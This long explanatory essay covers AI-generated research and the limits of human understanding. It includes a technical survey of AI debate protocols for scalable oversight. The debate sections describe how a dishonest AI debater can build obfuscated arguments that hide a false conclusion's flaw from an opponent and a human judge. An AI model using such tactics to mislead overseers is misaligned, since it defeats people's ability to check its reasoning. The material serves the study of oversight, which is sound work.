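Narayanan and Kapoor write that before geologists knew that continents move, many tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. More papers of that kind would not have led them to ask the right questions. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect that people will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes much better at answering them. They add that AI may eventually become better at formulating and prioritising questions too.

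Heidari and Mohseni think people should make the final choice even if an AI knows everyone's values. They compare such an AI to one that can predict an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting.

This is a good argument for letting people decide what research is for, but it doesn't show that they must understand the research. Patients can decide that they want a treatment for dementia without knowing any biochemistry. Deciding which protein to study first takes much more understanding, and an AI could make that kind of decision. The difficulty is that some technical choices also involve values, such as how much evidence to require before giving people a risky drug. Someone has to understand such a choice well enough to notice that it isn't purely technical.

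### Understanding for its own sake

If understanding is valuable in itself, no AI can supply that value while people remain ignorant. Thurston wrote of the joy of finding ways of thinking that explain and simplify. Heidari and Mohseni consider whether scientists could count AI systems as members of their community, so that the community would understand whatever the AI systems understood. They reply that people could then control the world but still could not explain it or contest what others say about it.

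The main objection to requiring understanding is the delay. If AI could find a cure years sooner, people would die while researchers insisted on understanding each step. Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while others study how it works. In an emergency, they would let researchers skip understanding altogether if the public or its representatives agree democratically and the researchers disclose that they skipped it. They admit that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

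In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't leave problems open just to protect a familiar way of working. A solved problem can still be a good exercise, though solving it again brings a professional mathematician much less credit.

### Illusions of understanding

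People are bad at judging how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to explain in writing how the devices work. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI makes scientists vulnerable to this illusion and two related ones:

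- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity:** they think an AI tool has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett expect better models to make the problem worse, because people more readily trust a model that is more convincing. They warn of a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less".

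Their paper is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how often these illusions occur. They also say that only some uses of AI may create such illusions. Heidari and Mohseni cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well afterwards, were worse at finding bugs, and weren't significantly faster. Heidari and Mohseni also cite evidence that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science, though they note that more capable systems might avoid this by deliberately varying their assumptions.

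People are probably least likely to overestimate their understanding of the most opaque results. Nobody who opened Alpöge's files could have thought they understood the proof. The risk is greater when an AI also writes a fluent explanation, especially if the explanation describes a different argument from the one Lean checked.

### More results and slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could increase scientific output while slowing progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by several measures progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades to be about as important as earlier ones, even though funding and staff had grown enormously. This may be partly because scientists can read only so much. When a field publishes too many papers to keep up with, researchers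 fall back on work that is already famous and pay less attention to unfamiliar ideas. If so, AI that makes papers easier to produce will make the problem worse.

Their other argument comes from Thurston's early career, when he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston partly blamed himself, because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. He had also thought that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for proving theorems. An AI that solves a field's famous problems could drive people away for the same reasons.

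Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that measures of progress are disputed. One measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources, and by that measure AlphaFold was not disruptive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that their essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the predictions they set out to answer were about much more capable systems. That objection is stronger now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is progress by any standard except one that requires understanding. But more capable AI doesn't give people more time to read, so the argument about attention still holds for anything people need to understand.

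### Will there be people to do the understanding?

A field can explain its AI-produced results only if enough people stay in it. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the three, all MIT students, had planned only a small questionnaire to support a letter to their department, but it spread to other universities.

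About 70% of the survey's respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026). About 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that 76.5% of those who answered the question would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Some had stopped discussing unfinished work because they feared a colleague would use AI to solve the problem first.

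These figures don't show how many people will leave. Respondents volunteered, so those who were worried may have been more likely to answer, and according to the survey report, the sample doesn't represent all mathematicians. People who say they are less likely to stay also haven't necessarily decided to leave. Many of the worries are about jobs, and 76.3% of those who answered thought AI would make a permanent academic post harder to get. On the other hand, almost everyone had answered before OpenAI released its October results, and the Riemann proof came later still.

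Universities could reduce some of the pressure by rewarding people who explain results. Doğan points out that they have long rewarded the number of papers instead, and thinks it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to treat explaining an AI-found result as research in its own right. They also propose three rules for results that arrive faster than people can understand them:

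- A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands should say so.
- Researchers should first try to understand results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect what people decide to pursue.

The first rule is hard to apply as a yes-or-no label. Rubinstein's guide explains only part of the Riemann proof, so the label would be more useful if it listed which parts people can explain. An AI-designed drug that works for unknown reasons might deserve attention before the Riemann proof does. Many theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof is very unlikely to fail, while the drug's trials may not have included the patients it would harm.

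## How does AI debate let a person judge an argument too long to follow?

Someone who can't follow an AI's argument can ask a second AI to look for mistakes in it. But they may not be able to tell whether an objection is right, and a reply may be just as hard to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the two AIs continue this exchange until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

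### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version of debate has four rules:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true, useful information.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss.

Developers would use the judge's decisions as the reward for training both AIs. After training, an AI could simply answer questions, with no debate.

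Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

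Each AI gives only its best reply to the last statement, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice answered the suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Alaska, her original answer, was not the best.

The full case for an answer is a tree with a branch for every possible reply to every statement, and it is usually far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree. That path is evidence about the rest because Bob would have taken any branch where he could beat Alice. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't judge a professional's opening move but can see who won the game. The outcome is good evidence only if both sides are strong, because Alice can win with a bad answer if Bob overlooks the best reply.

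Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. They ran one small test in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AIs chose which pixels it saw. That is encouraging, but the test did not let either AI lie about a pixel, and debaters who use words can lie about almost anything.

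### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues also proved that debate can settle the same questions as Shamir's interactive proofs if both AIs play perfectly, the judge is a polynomial-time program, and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. These questions form the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

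For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above it, so if Alice's two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong figure, and Alice splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about 20 additions and one test, instead of a million tests.

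A debate over the number of primes below 10^100 would take only about 333 rounds. But Alice and Bob would need to know the right counts, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 10^50 steps. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

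With such debaters, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one wrong step. If the computation has 2^30 (about a billion) elementary steps, the judge reads 33 bits. Thirty bits identify the step Bob chose, and the other three give its result and its two inputs. The paper proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

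### Human judgement as an oracle

Shamir's method needs only one prover, but the verifier must have the exact program whose result it is checking. Nobody can write a program that decides, as a person would, whether a study has a serious flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers. Shamir's theorem no longer holds for computations that consult an oracle. Debate still works, because Bob can point to a step where Alice has misreported the oracle's answer, and the judge can then check that step by querying the oracle.

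They also drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. Suppose an AI needs T steps to solve a problem. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The basic protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
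2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting human judgement at most once.

Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. If Bob objects that Alice left out a sound study, the judge has to consider only that study. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about this work, gives the example of Robert Moses, who wrote New York State laws that gave him far more power than the legislators who passed them realised. An equally skilled opponent could have shown them the few phrases that mattered.

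People often disagree about such questions, so in another version of the protocol Alice predicts the proportion who would say yes. If she predicts that 75% of people would call a study flawed and Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. This version works well only if small errors in the predictions have little effect on the final answer. It suits a question about the average opinion in a group, but not one about whether an odd number of people would say yes, because a single wrong prediction would reverse the answer.

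A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million answers about the disputed step, even if errors in the predictions were not amplified. Any practical version would have to use far fewer.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. An AI may have learned to reach the answer by a much shorter argument whose steps people can't judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers expanding only the step in dispute. If Alice's own argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. Expanding only one step reduces the total to 2,000, but this helps only if Bob can tell which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong.

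### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 proposal in debates between people and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. To prevent this in AI debates, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that has no information about which part of the argument is under attack.

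They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which have a false conclusion but a flaw that neither debater can locate efficiently. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it is prime and gives this argument:

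1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

Bob can run a test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of Alice's statements is false. But he doesn't know which one to attack. If he could always tell which range contained a factor, he could keep splitting the range until he found the factor. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end with a true statement about a range with no factor in it, and Alice will win.

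The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking individual steps is unlikely to show the judge which kind of argument it is, since almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are much harder to find than a mistake in his own proof. They had more trouble with physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. In their recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that is about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these two claims must be wrong too,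 but the debater may not know which. Repeating this many times produces a large argument with a well-hidden flaw.

Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and fragile. In two examples, the argument already had around 30 parts when the debaters had expanded less than half of it. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about one small point to side with the honest debater.

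An expert can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where a long argument for it fails. The expert's confidence may come from experience, or from a short argument that uses specialist concepts. The dishonest debater's argument is built from steps a layperson can follow, so what the expert knows may not help to find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be false only if many steps were wrong.

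### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

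In every round but the last, Bob's new estimates are compared with his earlier estimate for the claim they are meant to support. In the last round, his estimate is compared with a human judgement. Alice gains points if Bob is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses points if he is wrong in the other direction. The stakes rise each round so that Alice can make up for earlier losses by catching Bob late.

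Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that the number is the product of two large primes, and that the smaller one is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. He estimates that each range has a 10% chance of containing it and that exactly one does, which is consistent with his view that the number is not prime. Alice can gain only if she knows better than Bob where the factor is, and she doesn't.

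An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε,

Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose Alice's claim is true but depends on all of 100 sub-claims. Bob could say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim, so Alice would gain very little by correcting him. But if ρ is 4, Bob has to be off by at least 25 points on some sub-claim to reject a true claim outright.

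An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the current version is from July 2026.

In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the method, Barnes praised the technical work but pointed out that the method doesn't solve the examples in her original post. It excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that fails if one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that some true claims will lose for this reason, but say that this instability doesn't help false claims win. The paper suggests asking debaters for Lean proofs of mathematical sub-claims and using prover–estimator debate for the rest.

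Irving added that Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways he can't defend against. So a developer can't safely use last year's model as Bob to supervise a much better one.

The guarantee against false claims has other limits. It applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the correct answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The theorem's upper bound on the computing power Bob might need includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

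### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

In October 2026, the three authors who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li and colleagues illustrate it with the social science project mentioned earlier. Suppose Alice must defend a statistical assumption in her paper, and everyone agrees the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

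Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her. If the assumption is not justified, at most half of them really do, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed as supporting her. If Bob draws one of the listed papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one that she is wrong about. After eleven random draws, the chance that he has picked at least one is about 96%. He doesn't need to know which papers she is wrong about, so an obfuscated argument doesn't protect her.

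Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 of them support the assumption. A single mistake would reverse the conclusion, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses. The table gives other cases for 99 papers:

| Papers Alice lists as support | Fewest she is wrong about if the assumption is unjustified | Bob's minimum chance of picking one in a single draw |
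|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |

The same idea works for rules other than a majority vote. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He then draws a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob's chance of drawing one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

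The full protocol repeats this at several levels:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under the agreed rule.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a sub-claim at random as described above, and it becomes the current claim.
4. After d levels, a person answers the final question. Alice wins if her answer matches theirs.

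If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the sensitivity limit and d is the number of levels. Suppose each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, the sensitivity limit is 4 and there are five levels. A full check would involve 99^5 final questions, or about 9.5 billion. A single debate needs at most one answer from a person and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. At that minimum probability, 1,024 debates would expose the claim about 63% of the time, and about 3,070 debates would raise that to 95%.

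Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average. Their protocol also makes honesty each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

The protocol doesn't reduce the work of checking a long proof. Suppose Alice splits a million-line proof in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on. Both halves have to be right, so the sensitivity is only 2 at each level. But reaching a single line takes about 20 levels, and 2^20 is about a million, so Bob would need about as many debates as there are lines. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 has the same problem and would require an astronomical number of debates.

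Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject sensitive arguments when each step relies on imprecise human judgement. This is reasonable for a dispute that depends on one paper out of 99, but some good scientific arguments also depend on one measurement, such as the one at 60 degrees that would distinguish the two enzyme models. An honest Alice would need more evidence, perhaps from several laboratories. Brown-Cohen and Irving say enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But five laboratories that use the same faulty thermometer don't provide independent evidence, and the judge might not know they share it.

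### Limits of the black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, and all the final questions are different. Any method that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε must then consult human judgement at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

times. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.05, this is 922. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and he and the judge can see the whole argument. It counts Bob's correct predictions of human answers as well as questions put to real people, so a protocol could still ask people less often if Bob did more of the work.

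Cleverer rules for debate can therefore reduce the total work only slightly. A method that needs much less work would have to use knowledge of how people make judgements. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods like Shamir's could be adapted in this way. Developers do have the code of models trained to predict human judgements, so a proof about such a model's predictions might be possible. But it would not show that people agree with those predictions.

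Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate may not be realistic, because it needs two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They instead design interactive proofs with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. Earlier work had shown that no such method can work for every computation of this kind, because when every oracle answer matters, the verifier has to check them all.

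One solution applies to robust computations, where changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier needs only on the order of 100 spot checks, however many answers the computation uses. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another protocol needs only one query to the oracle, but the oracle's answers must follow a simple algebraic formula. That could work for a database, which can be converted into such a form, but probably not for human judgement.

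So one AI can be enough if the argument is robust. But Chen and colleagues' method requires an exact description of the whole computation in advance. Li and colleagues' method requires only an agreed rule for combining sub-claims, and Alice can develop her argument as the debate proceeds. This makes Li and colleagues' method easier to apply to a research paper, where nobody knows at the start which points will be disputed.

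### What the judge still has to do

All the debate protocols require the judge to answer the final question correctly. In the example with five levels, a false claim may be exposed in only one debate in 1,024. If the judge also wrongly rejects a true answer once in 1,000 debates, the results for true and false claims will look much the same. An honest Alice would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,070 debates without being wrongly rejected. Asking several people each final question would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if they all shared a misconception.

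During training, the judge's mistakes can also multiply. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn what the judge will accept, whereas earlier theory mostly assumed that they already knew. For any whole number d above 1, the paper constructs a worst case in which debaters with a perfect judge make at most d mistakes. If the judge is wrong in k debates, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. So with d = 50, ten bad decisions could lead to hundreds of mistakes. These examples are artificial, and nobody knows how often real training behaves this way, but they show that a low error rate in judging doesn't guarantee a low error rate in what the AI learns.

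The theory mostly sets aside human error by assuming that the oracle's answers are correct. If nearly everyone misjudges a certain kind of study, a debate can reach the wrong conclusion even when the debaters follow all the rules. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

The judge also has to recognise whether the sub-claims settle the claim above them. Li and colleagues require a rule for combining sub-claims that people can easily verify. In their example, the judge has to agree that a majority of correct papers is enough to justify the statistical assumption. But if the papers all studied large samples and Alice's sample is small, they could all be correct and the assumption could still be wrong for her data. Bob could raise this, and Barnes and Christiano's version of debate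 lets debaters argue about whether the sub-claims support the answer, but the judge would then have to understand why sample size matters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a large software change. Bob claims that one function gives the wrong result, and Alice traces through it to defend it. Bob then disputes what a library function does, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number, which takes no programming skill. But a judge who can't program may not be able to tell whether a different version would make the function fail.

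## What if the judge lacks the concepts the argument uses?

A debate can narrow to a one-line question that the judge still can't answer. Suppose two AIs argue about a proof like Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the final question is whether a particular theta lift is zero. A judge who doesn't know what a theta lift is can only guess. Splitting the question into smaller questions about theta lifts won't help, because they all use the term the judge doesn't know.

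A judge can sometimes ignore an unfamiliar concept earlier in the argument, but every debate protocol needs a correct answer to the final question. Whether anyone can close the concept gap there depends on the concept:

1. Someone can define it briefly in terms the judge already has.
2. A definition in familiar terms exists, but it is too long to be practical.
3. No definition exists that the judge could use.

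A concept the judge lacks causes little trouble if it can be defined briefly. In the earlier enzyme example, Alice might claim a sixteenfold speed-up at 60 degrees, and Bob might object that the enzyme denatures at about 50. If the judge doesn't know the word "denatures", Bob can explain that the enzyme loses its shape, as the proteins in an egg white do when cooked.

Alice might make a false claim entirely in familiar words, while Bob's correct objection may need a term the judge doesn't know. If Bob couldn't explain the term, Alice might win. So a judge can't avoid being misled by ruling against whichever AI uses an unfamiliar term.

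### Definitions that are too long

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes two forms of the same computation. The AI-judgeable form is short, but only an AI can judge its steps. The human-judgeable form reaches the same answer through steps a person can judge, but it might be about as long as the AI's entire training data.

The post argues that every AI argument should have a version that a human can judge. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a simple standard computer can carry out any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so the human version should be only polynomially longer than the AI's. It can still be far too long to judge in practice. If its length is the cube of the AI version's, 1,000 steps become a billion.

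The argument also concerns only whether a person could carry out the computation. With enough time, someone could do all the arithmetic in a neural network by hand and confirm its output without learning what any of the numbers stand for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that researchers already have the exact calculations behind a network's output and don't consider them enough to understand it. The formal model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* avoids this difficulty by requiring that every question, including those an AI can answer and a person can't, break down into steps a person can judge.

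When this assumption holds, debate can save an enormous amount of reading. Suppose Alice claims that an object has a certain property, and that the definition of the property lists five other properties the object must have. Each of those has a definition that lists five more, and so on for ten levels, until the definitions use only everyday words. The full unfolding ends in

5^10 = 9,765,625

everyday claims. There are about 2.4 million definitions on the way. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day would take almost 14 years. In a debate, Bob picks one property at each level that he says the object lacks. The judge reads ten definitions and rules on one everyday claim.

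This works only if Bob can tell which property is missing at each level. Otherwise, Alice has an obfuscated argument.

Learning the terms can also be much quicker than unfolding them. Suppose each level has only five terms, and every definition uses all five from the level below. The unfolding still has 9,765,625 end points, but it keeps repeating the same few definitions. Someone who learns each term once needs only 46 definitions, and can use them again in the next debate. Hewitt and colleagues similarly point out that people could describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, but that would be slow, and they couldn't combine the description with other words to make "houseboat" or "courthouse".

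### Checking that a definition fits

A judge who reaches the end of such a debate has checked that an object meets a definition, but the definition may pick out the wrong thing. Suppose Alice says that a new drug is well tolerated, which she defines as fewer than 5% of patients leaving the trial because of side effects. The judge understands every word, and the records show that 3% left. But if the trial counted deaths separately from patients who left, a lethal drug could meet the definition.

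Bob could point this out, and the judge would probably agree at once, because people know what "well tolerated" is supposed to mean. But if an AI had invented the term, the judge would have no independent idea of what the definition should cover. The judge could test the definition on cases with known answers, if there are any, much as mathematicians do with definitions in Lean.

A familiar word can also hide a concept gap, because a judge is less likely to ask about it than about an unknown word. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. They would give the machine's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody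 has studied.

### Will AI concepts resemble human ones?

There is a reasonable case that translation will usually be possible. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds will settle on similar concepts because the world favours those concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) provides some support for this. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, yet the researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

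Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a less encouraging pattern in another program that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which are closer to its choice of move. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien, which may be right, but those layers might instead have dropped information that was no longer needed.

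In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) describes what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed badly. A faithful translation of a human concept into an AI's terms might be too long to fit in the AI. People couldn't reliably give such a system instructions, because it couldn't represent what their words mean. Tools for reading its internal workings would find only loose correlations. Wentworth estimates the probability of this kind of failure at about 10–20%.

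He is mostly concerned with translating human concepts for AIs, while a judge in a debate needs the AI's concepts translated for humans, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq argues that an AI built to predict people would need the concepts they use to describe themselves, even if those concepts are incoherent. Such an AI could phrase an explanation in human terms, but it might also have concepts that those terms can't adequately express. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares this to a modern physicist arriving in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. The physicist would know what people there meant by "fire", but would have great trouble explaining a transistor to them.

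In the same essay, Wentworth expects AIs to share people's concepts for things they perceive, such as dogs and chairs, and to develop alien ones for theories. People have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics but kept much the same concept of a dog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views the essay discusses, replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker, such as "easy to understand". These views are compatible, because an AI could know about electrons and also have better concepts that no physicist has thought of. Both suggest that everyday concepts are a poor guide to how well people will follow AI research.

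Carter (2026) applies the worry to science as a whole in *The Legibility Problem*. The title refers to the risk that AI-produced knowledge will be incompatible with human understanding, perhaps because its concepts don't map onto human ones. Germ theory and quantum mechanics each required scientists to adopt new concepts, and such changes took generations. Carter thinks AI systems could make similar changes in months. Groups of AI agents might also develop their own conventions and write mainly for each other.

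Carter argues that people can't use discoveries that nobody can interpret. His own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests that this is too strong. Doctors have used metformin for decades without fully understanding how it works, because patients and trials could show that it does. He adds that people developed the drug through a long chain of experiments they did understand, and that an AI-designed drug might lack such a history. He proposes a "translation layer" between human and AI science, including systems built to explain findings rather than make them.

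### Teaching chess champions

The most direct evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, z, and explores many possible continuations before it moves. For each concept, the researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

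v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ comes from the continuation AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ from a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the lists that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, which usually leaves most entries at zero. The result measures something that is more present in AlphaZero's plan than in the alternatives. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids. Nobody has to name the concept or know what to look for.

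The researchers then tested whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and testing it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they didn't appear new to people. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

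Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the surviving concepts:

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

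Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The grandmasters never saw a name or definition for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth a third less. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice.

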